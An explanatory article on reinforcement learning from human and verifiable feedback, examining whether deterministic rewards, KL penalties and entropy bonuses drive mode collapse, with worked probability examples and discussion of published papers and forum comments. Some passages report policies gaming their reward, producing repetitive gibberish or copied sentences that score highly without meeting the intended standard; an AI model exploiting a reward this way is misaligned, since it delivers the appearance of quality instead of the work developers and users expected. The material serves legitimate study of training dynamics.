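# Deterministic rewards and output entropy in reinforcement learning from feedback

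## What is being rewarded, and what does entropy measure?

Reinforcement learning from feedback trains a language model on scores for its own outputs. The forum post *Mysteries of mode collapse* includes an anecdote about an OpenAI model that was trained for too long on a score for positive sentiment and ended every story with a wedding party. This kind of training has two main forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores stand in for people's preferences, and developers use them to turn a model that merely continues text into a usable assistant. ChatGPT made this form widely known. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether the model's answer to a mathematics or programming problem is correct.

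Both forms usually score text with a fixed function, which has raised the suspicion that a model that learned to maximise the score could in principle find the highest-scoring text and produce nothing else, even if readers found it monotonous or poor. Whether training pushes models that way, and whether the fixed score is the cause, depends on what the training rewards and which kind of variety is measured.

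### The training loop

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. It produces an output by sampling one token at a time, and the output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution π(y|x) over outputs y for each prompt x. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model that training started from.

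One round of training begins with a prompt from a dataset. The policy samples one or more outputs for it, and a scoring function gives each output a single number, the reward. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's parameters to make outputs with high rewards more probable and outputs with low rewards less probable. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran an early version of this loop on GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. In their story task, the prompt was a book excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens, and the policy wrote the next 24. It did this about two million times, in batches of 1,024.

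Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *MaD-RL* that standard methods score each output on its own. If the policy writes the same cheerful story a thousand times, the thousandth copy gets the same reward as the first.

RLHF and RLVR use the same training loop but differ in where the reward comes from, according to Wolfe's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*. In RLHF, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human judgements. Ziegler and colleagues showed people four continuations of a text, asked them to pick the best, and fitted the network so that its scores predicted the picks. They asked for comparisons because people struggled to give consistent absolute ratings. With two options instead of four, the usual loss is −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the preferred output, r₂ is the score of the other, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).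 If two scores differ by 2, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer the higher-scoring output 88% of the time.

A classifier reward is the score from a network that detects some property of text, so it needs no human comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a classifier on Amazon reviews and used its log odds that a text was positive. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) instead derived a reward between 0 and 2 from a sentiment classifier's probability. Increasing the log odds from 8 to 10 raises the probability of "positive" only from 99.97% to 99.995%, so a reward based on probability hardly changes, while one based on log odds goes up by 2. The log-odds reward has no built-in ceiling, so it keeps rising as text becomes more extreme.

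An answer checker gives a reward of 1 or 0. It typically extracts the final answer and compares it with the known solution, so an output that reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning still gets 1. Developers also mix reward sources. Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI account of ChatGPT's updates that mentions reward signals from "a variety of sources".

### Deterministic and noisy rewards

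A reward is deterministic if scoring the same prompt and output always gives the same number. Yu, Li and Wu (2026) write this for an answer checker in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* as H(R | Y, x) = 0, which means that no uncertainty about the reward R remains given the prompt x and the output Y. A classifier and a frozen reward model also meet the definition, ignoring small numerical differences between machines. The policy is still random because it samples its outputs.

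Human raters often disagree. When two of the labellers hired by Ziegler and colleagues judged the same four story continuations for sentiment, they chose the same one 38% of the time, against 25% for random picking. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other only 62% of the time. A reward taken directly from one randomly chosen rater per output would therefore be noisy, since the same text could get different scores on different occasions. A language model acting as judge would also give a noisy reward if its verdict were sampled, but a deterministic one if the reward were always, say, its probability for "good".

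Training a reward model converts the first kind of signal into the second. Suppose 60% of raters prefer output A to output B. A well-fitted reward model puts A ahead by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, and from then on A beats B by 0.41 every single time. The disagreement survives only in the size of the gap. (In one variant Ziegler and colleagues collected new labels during training and refitted the reward model 19 times, so scores could shift between refits, but they stayed fixed from one refit to the next.)

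### What the updates maximise

The basic objective is the expected reward, the average score over prompts and the outputs that the policy samples for them. If the reward is noisy, the average is also taken over the noise. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the update takes the parameter change that would make each sampled output more probable and multiplies it by a number representing how good that output was.

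That number is usually the advantage, meaning the reward minus a baseline such as the average reward for the same prompt. If the policy samples eight answers and two are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled output reduces the variance of the updates without changing their expected value.

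The three algorithms that come up most often differ in how they estimate the advantage and how far they let one batch move the policy:

- REINFORCE, the oldest, samples outputs, subtracts a baseline from the rewards and takes the step just described.
- PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) takes several steps on the same batch, and removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio. With a limit of 20%, a well-rewarded token that had probability 0.10 at sampling time earns no further credit beyond 0.12. PPO also trains a second network to predict the reward, which lets it assign a separate advantage to each token, as Lambert notes.
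- GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) keeps PPO's limit but drops the second network. It samples a group of outputs per prompt and compares each reward with the group's average, as in the example of the eight answers. Developers use it mostly for checkable problems.

Many training runs add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In the version that Ziegler and colleagues used, the policy maximises

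$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)},$$

where ρ is the reference model and β sets the price of moving away from it. An output that the policy has made ten times more probable than it was under the reference model pays 2.3β. At β = 0.1, the value they used for summarising news articles, that comes to 0.23 points of reward. They gave several reasons for the penalty: it works as a bonus for randomness, it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid, and in the story tasks it was their only safeguard for coherence, since the labellers judged style alone. In RLVR the penalty has become less common, and Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models switch it off entirely.

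### Entropy, and entropy of what

Entropy measures how uncertain the result of a random draw is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it equals −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. A policy that gives four answers with equal probability has an entropy of 2 bits. If it gives one of them 97% of the time and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of answers, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second, although all four answers remain possible in both. Many papers use natural logarithms and report entropy in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

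Training software usually logs token entropy, the policy's average uncertainty about its next token. Entropy over whole outputs adds up this uncertainty along the text. For outputs of 200 tokens at a modest 0.3 bits per token, it is about 60 bits, which corresponds to more than a billion billion equally likely texts, though those texts may differ only in wording.

Suppose one policy answers every request for a weekend plan by suggesting a walk in the country. Each answer is 20 tokens long, and at ten of those tokens the policy chooses between two synonyms with equal probability. It can produce 1,024 different texts, so its output entropy is 10 bits and its token entropy is 0.5 bits, but its entropy over meanings is zero because the advice never changes. A second policy suggests a walk, a museum, a film or a swim with equal probability, each in one fixed sentence of 20 tokens. Its output entropy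 is only 2 bits and its token entropy 0.1 bits, but its entropy over meanings is also 2 bits because each text gives different advice. Ranking the two by token entropy would therefore place the policy with less varied advice higher.

Yu and colleagues make the same separation for mathematics problems, where the "meaning" of a correct output is the solution strategy it uses. They also split entropy by reward. Because a deterministic checker sorts every output into correct or incorrect without any randomness of its own, the entropy over outputs divides exactly:

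$$H(Y) = H(R) + p_{+} H(Y \mid \text{correct}) + p_{-} H(Y \mid \text{incorrect}),$$

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect output. Suppose a policy starts out with four correct and four incorrect outputs, all equally likely, for 3 bits in total. Training could remove the four errors and leave the correct outputs evenly spread, which gives 2 bits. It could also leave the errors alone and pile the whole correct half onto a single output, and that gives 2 bits as well. The logged entropy would fall by the same amount in a run that had gone very well and in one that had only lost variety.

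Their experiments partly support this. They trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on six different RLVR objectives, and ranking the runs by final entropy did not rank them by accuracy. One objective, GTPO, reduced token entropy to nearly zero early in training, yet its models still solved 61% and 71% of the problems in MATH500, a standard mathematics test. The best 7B result was 77.2%. Failed attempts also had higher token entropy than successful ones in all six runs at both sizes, so some of the entropy that training removes is uncertainty that leads to wrong answers. Each configuration was trained only once, so the finer rankings are uncertain, but one accurate run with almost no token entropy is enough to show that accuracy doesn't require high token entropy.

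### Narrow is not the same as bad

Entropy collapse, mode collapse and degenerate output are easily confused. Entropy collapse is a rapid fall in token entropy during training. Mode collapse occurs when the policy concentrates on a few kinds of output although others are as good or nearly as good. A degenerate output scores well on the reward but is repetitive, off-topic or poor by the standard the reward was meant to express.

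Usage in the literature is looser. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* defines mode collapse as a large increase in the model's confidence in its output, which is closer to entropy collapse. *Mysteries of mode collapse* argues against equating the two. Its author asked text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, whether bugs are real, and got nearly the same reply every time: there is no one answer. Raising the sampling temperature, a setting that flattens the token probabilities, to 1.4 changed little. At 1.9 the text soon broke down into word salad, but up to that point it still followed the old template. More randomness per token had not brought back the other sensible replies. (The author had blamed RLHF and later corrected this: the model had apparently not undergone it. The observation about temperature does not depend on the cause.)

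A policy can produce a narrow range of outputs and still be good. Kulkarni and colleagues started from models that solved mathematics problems in five languages in nearly equal shares, then rewarded only correctness. The policy drifted toward answering mostly in Chinese on one set of problems and mostly in Spanish on another. This mode collapse over languages is a loss for someone who wanted the mixture, but it doesn't make a correct solution wrong.

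Output can also be both varied and bad. Ziegler and colleagues trained two policies on their sentiment classifier without a KL penalty. The first produced the same gibberish, which included "easily easily easily", for every prompt they printed. The second received an entropy bonus, an extra reward for randomness, and its gibberish varied from sample to sample. Both reached a mean score of about 8, or 99.97% positive.

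It is not always clear whether narrow outputs are degenerate. The same paper's summarisers, trained on human preferences, learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 98% of the time for news articles. This style is very narrow, but 29 of 30 sampled news summaries made only statements that the article supported, compared with 6 of 30 before training, and labellers preferred the copied summaries to ones written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers simply checked for copying because it was quick. Whether these outputs count as degenerate depends on whether the summaries were judged on accuracy or on writing quality, and the instructions to labellers had not said that copying was a fault.

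Any such result raises two separate questions. The first is what the best solution of the objective looks like, which can be worked out mathematically from the reward, the reference model and β alone. For instance, Dymetman (2026) observes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that with a 0-or-1 reward and no penalty, a policy that always repeats one correct answer scores exactly the same as a policy that spreads over all of them. The second question is what the updates do before they reach the best solution, with finite samples and a limited number of steps. Ziegler and colleagues could compare the two directly, because for a known reward and a given KL divergence they could calculate the best policy (the tilted distribution) and estimate its score. After two million samples their trained policies still scored well below it, and much longer training closed most of the gap. A model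 whose training is stopped at an ordinary point may therefore be narrow because of the objective, the route the updates took, or both.

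## Does a deterministic reward have a single best output?

For one prompt x, the expected reward of a policy is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\, r(x,y),$$

which is each output's reward weighted by how often the policy produces it. Every probability appears once, multiplied by a fixed number, so J is linear in the probabilities. If the policy shifts a probability of ε from output b to output a, J changes by ε(r(a) − r(b)), no matter how much has already shifted. When a scores higher, every shift of the same size brings the same gain until b has no probability left.

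Suppose a model knows three knock-knock jokes with rewards of 0.81, 0.80 and 0.30. Alternating between the two best gives an average of 0.805, and always telling the first gives 0.81. The gain is tiny, but there are no diminishing returns that would make it sensible to stop partway. The writer and researcher Gwern used the same case in a comment under *Mysteries of mode collapse*. (A language model gives every output some probability above zero, so in practice training can approach "always the first joke" without quite getting there.)

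### One winner, several, or none

A deterministic reward can have one best output, several, or none, and Dymetman distinguishes these cases. If one output has the highest reward, the best policy always produces it. If several tie for the highest reward, any policy that produces only those outputs is optimal. If every output has a lower reward than some other output, there is no best policy. This could happen with a log-odds sentiment score and texts of unlimited length, if a longer and more cheerful text could always score higher. A length limit rules this out because it leaves a finite number of texts.

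With an answer checker, several outputs usually tie for the highest reward. Dymetman uses a toy problem with five possible outputs, three of them correct. The reference model gives the correct outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and each wrong output 0.25, so it is right half the time. A policy that produces only the correct outputs, in the same proportions as the reference model, gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 and has an expected reward of 1. A policy that always produces the first output, the least likely correct one under the reference model, also has an expected reward of 1. Every policy that produces only correct outputs has this same expected reward, which Dymetman calls a degeneracy of the objective.

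The flat region contains only policies that never make a mistake. Two of Dymetman's other candidates sometimes do. One is correct 93% of the time and keeps the original proportions among its correct outputs. The other is correct 98% of the time but gives the same output 88% of the time. The second has an expected reward 0.05 higher, with no penalty for its loss of variety.

A learned reward model is different because its scores are real numbers, and two good answers will almost never get exactly the same score. If two equally useful paraphrases score 2.317 and 2.316, the optimal policy always gives the first.

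When an answer checker gives a 0-or-1 reward and several outputs are correct, any policy that gives only correct outputs is optimal without an entropy term, however it divides probability among them. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, instead claim that any optimal policy in this setting puts all its probability on one correct output. Their proof relies on the fundamental theorem of linear programming, by which a linear objective has an optimum at some corner of the region of possible policies. Each corner is a policy that always gives the same output. The theorem doesn't rule out other optima away from the corners, and when several corners tie, every mixture of them is also optimal.

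This weakens their explanation of one experiment. When they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and their measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They call overconfidence a structural consequence of the objective. But when several outputs are correct, the objective allows the model to concentrate on one of them without requiring it, so the updates are probably at least part of the cause.

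Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) think the usual explanations for collapse, too little exploration and too weak a penalty, are incomplete. They show that under idealised learning dynamics, the logarithm of the ratio between two outputs' probabilities changes at a rate proportional to the difference in their rewards. Suppose two outputs start out equally likely, their rewards differ by 0.2, and the log ratio grows by 0.2 per unit of training time. After 10 units, the higher-reward output has 88% of their combined probability, and after 25 units it has over 99%.

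When two outputs have the same reward, the same rule leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. An idealised learner trained with an answer checker would therefore eliminate incorrect outputs and keep the correct ones in their original proportions. Real training samples a finite number of outputs, so chance alone can change those proportions.

### What happens when raters disagree

So far the reward has been deterministic. To see whether that is what produces the single winner, suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, and each rater gives 1 to the answer they prefer and 0 to the other. If the reward is the average over all raters, A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4, every time. A policy that gives A with probability p has an expected reward of

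$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p.$$

This is highest at p = 1, where it equals 0.6. A policy that copies the raters' split and gives A 60% of the time gets only 0.52.

Now suppose that after each output the developer picks one rater at random and uses that rater's 1 or 0 as the reward. The reward is noisy, but it still averages 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so the expected reward is still 0.4 + 0.2p and the best policy is still "always A". Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the best strategy for guessing its tosses is to always guess heads. That is right 60% of the time, while guessing heads on a random 60% of tosses and tails on the rest is right 52% of the time.

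The general proof takes one line. Write the noisy reward as R = r(x,y) + ε, where ε averages zero for every prompt and output. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\big(r(x,y) + \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\,|\,x,y]\big) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\, r(x,y).$$

The noise averages out for every policy, so the noisy reward and its deterministic average rank all policies identically, ties included. The single optimum therefore comes from scoring outputs one at a time and averaging the scores, which also happens with a noisy reward, and not from determinism. Noise still affects individual updates, and so affects how quickly and reliably training approaches the optimum. A reward model fitted to the same raters puts A ahead by 0.41 instead of 0.2, but the size of the gap doesn't affect the optimum unless the objective includes a KL penalty.

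The proof needs three conditions, and they fail in different ways.

- **The noise must average zero for each output.** If hurried raters tend to approve long answers without reading them, long answers get a higher average. That is a bias in the reward, and it can change which output wins, but there is still normally one winner.
- **The noise must not depend on the policy.** Suppose raters get tired of answers they see often, so that A's average is 0.6 − 0.3p and B's is 0.4 − 0.3(1 − p). The expected reward becomes 0.1 + 0.8p − 0.6p², which is highest when the policy gives A two thirds of the time. Here a mixture really is best. A frozen reward model can't produce this effect, because its input contains nothing about how often the policy has given the same answer before.
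- **The developer must care only about the average.** Suppose every rater gives a third answer, C, a score of 0.55. The average favours A, at 0.6. But A's scores have a variance of 0.24, and a developer who subtracts half the variance from the mean gets 0.48 for A and 0.55 for C.

Mixing doesn't help even in the last case. The variance of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the variances of its parts, so a mixture can't do better than its best component. A variance penalty changes the best policy from "always A" to "always C".

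### Why a score per output cannot specify a fair die

For some requests, the right behaviour is a distribution over outputs. Suppose a user asks for a fair die roll, and the developer wants each face to come up one time in six. A reward that scores single outputs gives each face one number. If one number is the highest, the best policy always answers with that face. If all six are equal, the fair policy is optimal, but so is a policy that always answers "four". No choice of six numbers makes the fair policy the only optimum. Adding noise to the reward doesn't help, because expected reward depends only on the six averages.

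Pretraining, by contrast, can favour a spread of probabilities rather than a single output. A base model learns to predict text, and its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. On a long record of fair die rolls, this loss is lowest only if the model gives each face a probability of 1/6. A model that gives nearly all its probability to "four" incurs a large loss whenever another face comes up. *Mysteries of mode collapse* suggests that extreme confidence in one specific continuation is a sign of a different kind of training, because prediction favours calibrated probabilities. In the post, text-davinci-002 leaned towards the highest number when prompted for the result of a fair die roll.

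A reward can make the fair die the only optimum if it scores more than one output at a time. For example, the reward could be 1 if two independent rolls differ and 0 if they match. If face i has probability pᵢ, the expected reward is 1 − Σpᵢ². It reaches its maximum of 5/6 only when all six faces are equally likely, and a die that always lands on four gets 0. The optimum is unique because the squared terms make this objective strictly concave in the probabilities, whereas the expected reward for a single roll is linear.

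### Do users want a distribution?

Paul Christiano, who had worked on learning from human feedback at OpenAI, raised this limitation in the discussion under *Mysteries of mode collapse* (November 2022). He pointed out that the reward is a function of the prompt and the completion, so it cannot depend on the distribution of the model's outputs. People's real preferences do depend on that distribution, because many copies of a model run side by side. His example was best-of-N sampling, where someone draws N outputs and keeps the best, so there is no benefit to drawing more than one if all N are the same.

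The 60/40 case shows how much this can matter. Suppose the users split the same way as the raters, and each user sees two independently sampled answers and is satisfied if either is their favourite. "Always A" satisfies 60% of users. A policy that gives A with probability p satisfies

$$0.6\,\big(1-(1-p)^2\big) + 0.4\,\big(1-p^2\big),$$

which is highest at p = 0.6, where 76% of users are satisfied. With two draws, copying the raters' split is exactly right. A reward that scores each answer separately would still favour "always A".

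Christiano thought that a model would still reach a reasonable randomised strategy in the limit, though it might take orders of magnitude more labels. It isn't clear how, because with fixed scores nothing in the die example pushes the model toward the fair policy, however many labels go into the scores. His prediction seems to need scores that change when the policy overproduces some outputs, for instance because raters keep labelling new samples and start to object to the repetition. He thought the problem was worth fixing, but that it was reasonable for OpenAI to prioritise it according to how often customers cared.

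Christiano also argued that much of the loss of randomness is an improvement. Suppose a user asks whether a claim is true, and the model assigns it a probability of 80%. A model that samples from possible answers would say "Yes" to 80% of users and "No" to the rest. He wrote that the intended behaviour is to say "Probably" every time, and he thought that users often, perhaps usually, want this. People who use base models already lower the sampling temperature for similar reasons.

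A score for each output is enough to train a model to say "Probably" when it is unsure, because the word puts the uncertainty into the text, where the reward can depend on it. Suppose an answer expresses a confidence c that a claim is true, and the reward is 1 − (c − t)², where t is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the claim has an 80% chance of being true, answering "Yes" (c = 1) earns 0.8 on average. Sampling "Yes" 80% of the time and "No" (c = 0) 20% of the time earns 0.68. "Probably", read as c = 0.8, earns 0.84, the highest average possible.

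Ma and colleagues train models on a similar principle. The model states its confidence after its reasoning, and the tokens of that statement are trained on a separate reward for calibration. Across five mathematics benchmarks, calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.435 for the original Qwen3-8B and 0.128 after this training, with accuracy about the same as under plain GRPO. So a model can express uncertainty well under a reward that scores one output at a time. This doesn't help with requests for story ideas, though, where a user wants several different answers rather than one with a probability attached.

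### One scale of goodness, or many

Another explanation in the same discussion was that raters have to judge everything on a single scale of goodness. A commenter called xuan suggested thinking of a base model as a mixture of conversational agents, which in effect samples a goal and then samples words that suit it. Ratings on a single scale shift the mixture toward the few goals that do well on that scale. The output then contains less gibberish, but it also reflects less of the variety in what people want. If this is right, xuan reasoned, developers could reduce the collapse by asking raters separately whether a response is interesting, helpful or accurate, and by training the model to reproduce a distribution over goals instead of maximising one reward, as PPO does.

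Gwern agreed and added that a base model has to infer from the prompt what kind of author it is imitating, but RLHF removes that uncertainty because all the feedback comes from "a single deterministic agent", the reward model. He proposed conditioning both the reward model and the policy on the rater's identity. If one rater thinks that birds aren't real and another thinks the question is silly, their views don't need to be merged into one universal score. A developer could then choose a rater to suit the task, or draw one at random for variety.

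Gwern's diagnosis depends little on the reward being deterministic. In the 60/40 example, picking a random rater after each output left "always A" as the best policy. Suppose instead that the rater is picked before the policy writes, and the prompt includes the rater's identity. The best policy then gives each rater the answer they prefer, so its expected reward rises from 0.6 to 1, and over many draws it gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. The raters and the random draw are the same in both versions, and the only change is that the policy receives the result of the draw before it writes. Each rater still has only one best answer, so the variety comes entirely from the draw. If the reader is not the rater whose identity was drawn, the chance that the answer matches the reader's preference falls to 0.52, below the 0.6 for "always A".

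Gwern's illustration is harder to defend for a model trained on rewards. He imagined 100 raters who each choose a random number from 1 to 10, and a model that memorises every rater's choice. If the model is asked to answer as rater 101, who was not in its training data, it should spread its probability over all ten numbers, and the user can ask for rater 102 to get a second random number. That works for a model trained to predict what raters write, because accurate prediction requires matching the distribution of their answers. A reward model, however, would have no information about rater 101, so it would give the ten numbers nearly equal scores. A policy that maximised those scores would settle on whichever number scored slightly higher. Conditioning on real raters helps with differences in taste, but it doesn't solve the die problem.

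Replying to xuan, Christiano accepted the description of a base model as picking a goal at random and then pursuing it. He agreed that this in some sense reflects the plurality of human goals, but doubted that it was a good way to reflect them. He thought a user would want either to choose the goal or to have the model optimise an aggregate of several goals, and that a deterministic reward function is probably the best way to do either. Drawing goals at random from web text gives people something nobody has deliberately chosen. He still saw other good reasons to want a pure base model. Another commenter objected that a plurality of goals doesn't explain every case. When text-davinci-002 favours 97 as a random number, it is hard to name a conversational goal for which 97 is the best answer.

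Christiano's position fits questions on which raters disagree because some of them are mistaken. If 60% of raters say that a proof is valid and 40% say that it is not, nobody benefits from a model that outputs "valid" 60% of the time. His position fits less well if the disagreement is about taste and the model has no information about which group the user belongs to. If each person sees one answer, always answering A still satisfies the most people, but the same 40% always get the answer they like less.

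### Rewards that keep the disagreement

A standard reward model gives a divisive answer the same score as a mediocre one with the same average rating. If 60% of raters give an answer 1 and the rest give it 0, its average is 0.6, the same as an answer that every rater scores 0.6. Distributional preference learning instead trains the reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each output, for example a mean and a variance. The developer can then see which outputs are contested and treat them with more caution.

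The extra information doesn't by itself make a mixture optimal, because training still requires a single number to maximise. If the developer summarises each output's predicted scores separately, whether by the mean, the 10th percentile or the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, each output again has a fixed score, and expected reward is still linear in the policy's probabilities. A cautious summary favours the answer that everyone scores at 0.6 over the divisive one, and the best policy then gives that answer every time.

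The disagreement can lead to a mixture if the developer reverses the order of the averaging. Take the two groups of raters again, and first work out how often the policy satisfies each group, which is p for those who prefer A and 1 − p for those who prefer B. Then combine the two results in a way that gives more weight to improvements for the worse-served group, for instance by maximising

$$0.6 \log p + 0.4 \log (1-p).$$

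The best policy now gives A exactly 60% of the time. Always giving A or always giving B is the worst possible choice, because it gives one group zero satisfaction and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. All the ratings behind this objective are deterministic. To use it, the developer has to know which raters belong together and estimate each group's satisfaction over many outputs. A person who sees one answer also gets their favourite less often on average, 52% of the time compared with 60% when the policy always gives A.

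## How far does the KL penalty prevent collapse?

Without a penalty, moving a little probability from output b to output a brings the same gain every time, so the best policy moves all of it. The KL penalty adds a cost that grows as the move goes on. With ρ for the reference model, the objective for one prompt becomes

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y|x) \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}.$$

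Moving a tiny amount ε from b to a now changes the objective by

$$\varepsilon \left[ r(a) - r(b) - \beta \left( \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)} - \log\frac{\pi(b)}{\rho(b)} \right) \right].$$

At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, both logarithms are zero, and only the rewards matter. As a becomes more likely than it was under the reference model and b less likely, the bracket shrinks. When it reaches zero, there is nothing to gain by moving probability in either direction. Rearranging that condition gives the ratio rule:

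$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\rho(a)}{\rho(b)} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right).$$

The odds of two outputs are their reference odds times exp(reward gap/β). Since this holds for every pair, it determines the whole optimal policy, which is the tilted distribution

$$p_\beta(y|x) = \frac{\rho(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman credits Korbak and colleagues (2022) with the result and proves it by rewriting the objective as β(log Z − KL(π‖p_β)). The KL term is zero if the policy equals the tilted distribution and positive otherwise, so there is exactly one optimum. Maximising reward under a KL penalty therefore amounts to copying one particular distribution. Whether the penalty prevents collapse depends on how spread out that distribution is, and on whether training gets there.

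### The 60/40 split under a penalty

In the earlier example, raters prefer answer A to answer B by 60% to 40%. A well-fitted reward model gives A a reward that is higher than B's by log 1.5, about 0.41, so the ratio rule multiplies the reference odds by 1.5 to the power 1/β. The table gives the optimal policy's probability for A.

| Reference model's probability for A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
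|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 20% | 27% | 36% | 94% |
| 80% | 86% | 90% | 99.6% |

Only one of the nine cells reproduces the raters' split. With a small β, the policy outputs A almost every time, regardless of its starting probabilities. With a large β, it mostly keeps the reference model's output probabilities, which may be unrelated to the raters' preferences.

The units of the reward matter too, because only the ratio of reward to β enters the formula. If the reward is the raters' average score instead (0.6 for A and 0.4 for B), the gap is 0.2, and from equal reference odds the policy gives A 55% of the time at β = 1 and 88% at β = 0.1. Copying β from one project to another therefore makes little sense unless the rewards have the same scale. Random noise in the reward still doesn't change the optimum if it averages zero for each output, because the penalty term doesn't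 contain the reward.

### Matching the raters exactly

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, treat the matching cell as the goal. They call a policy preference matching if each output's probability is proportional to exp(reward), which extends the 60/40 pattern from two answers to any number. Their motivating case is a 51/49 split. With a KL penalty of β = 0.01 and equal reference odds, the ratio rule implies that the optimal policy still gives the majority answer 98% of the time.

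They then asked which penalties lead to preference matching. For a penalty that depends only on the output's own probability, the condition for an optimum becomes a differential equation, whose solutions are −log π plus terms that don't affect the best policy. The average of −log π over outputs is the entropy, so an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1 produces the match.

The KL penalty contains such a bonus and something else besides. Its negative splits into two parts:

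$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\rho) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y|x) \log \rho(y|x).$$

The first part rewards variety, and the second rewards outputs that were already likely under the reference model. The second part is why the second and third rows of the table differ from 60% even at β = 1. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. If the reference model gives A 1% and B 99%, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives A only 1.5%, even though most raters prefer A. Xiao and colleagues also show that other divergences in the same family (f-divergences) don't remove this bias, because the optimum is still the reference probability multiplied by some function of the reward.

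To see how common extreme odds are, they sampled pairs of responses to real prompts and computed the reference model's preference within each pair. It was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length is responsible, which is plausible because a hundred extra tokens with a probability of 0.8 each make a text about five billion times less likely. But this explanation also weakens the finding as evidence about minority opinions. An opinion can be worded in a vast number of ways, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those wordings, so two texts can differ in probability by a factor of billions even when the opinions they express are equally common.

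When Xiao and colleagues dropped the reference model and kept only the entropy bonus, the small language model OPT-1.3B stopped producing natural text. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable each token is, was about 2,344, against 7 under the ordinary penalty. For the larger Llama-2-7B, the difference was only 7.15 against 5.48. The ratio rule suggests why the text can degrade. A gibberish text that scores 10 points below a good one is about 22,000 times less likely, but there are far more than 22,000 times as many gibberish texts. The reference model keeps their total probability low, as well as preserving variety.

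Their compromise applies the entropy bonus only to texts that are likely enough under the reference model, and the ordinary KL penalty to the rest. On Llama-2-7B, the average divergence between the model's and the reward model's preferences within a pair fell from 2.23 to 1.57. The match improved, but the outputs became less random, with entropy falling from 1.05 to 0.79, and their average length rose from 108 to 254 tokens. The divergence measure also has the weakness just described, because it compares individual texts and not the opinions in them.

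### Is it enough that every output stays possible?

Korbak, Perez and Buckley argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is better viewed as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the tilted distribution as the posterior. This view of the penalty is more reassuring because it implies that an update never removes an output that the prior allowed.

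In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train a generator to insert errors into correct reasoning steps and a detector to catch them. Their objective includes a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, and they argue formally in an appendix that these prevent mode collapse. If the reference model gives every output a probability above zero, so does the optimal policy, because it multiplies each of those probabilities by a positive number. They conclude that the generator "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

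The proof is correct, but "above zero" is a very weak requirement. An ordinary language model gives every output some probability above zero even when trained with no penalty, so the guarantee holds both for a varied policy and for one that gives the same output in all but one of a trillion samples. Juneja and colleagues note that the optimum concentrates on the best outputs as the penalty's weight approaches zero.

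The guarantee is weak at their own settings, which give the penalty and the entropy bonus a weight of 0.01 each. With both terms, an output's optimal probability is proportional to exp(reward/0.02) times the square root of its reference probability, a special case of a formula that GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues derive in the paper discussed next. An error gets a reward of 1 if it fools the detector and 0 if the detector catches it. If one error fools the detector 70% of the time and another, equally likely at the start, 50% of the time, the optimal generator makes the first about 22,000 times as often. That figure assumes a fixed detector, but theirs keeps learning, so an error the generator favours would soon stop fooling it. This may preserve variety more than either regularising term does.

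### How small gaps become large ones

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) examines the policy that would result if training solved the objective perfectly. It counts a solution as multimodal only if all high-reward outputs have a high probability. This is closer to what a user means by variety than full support, which only requires every output to have a nonzero probability.

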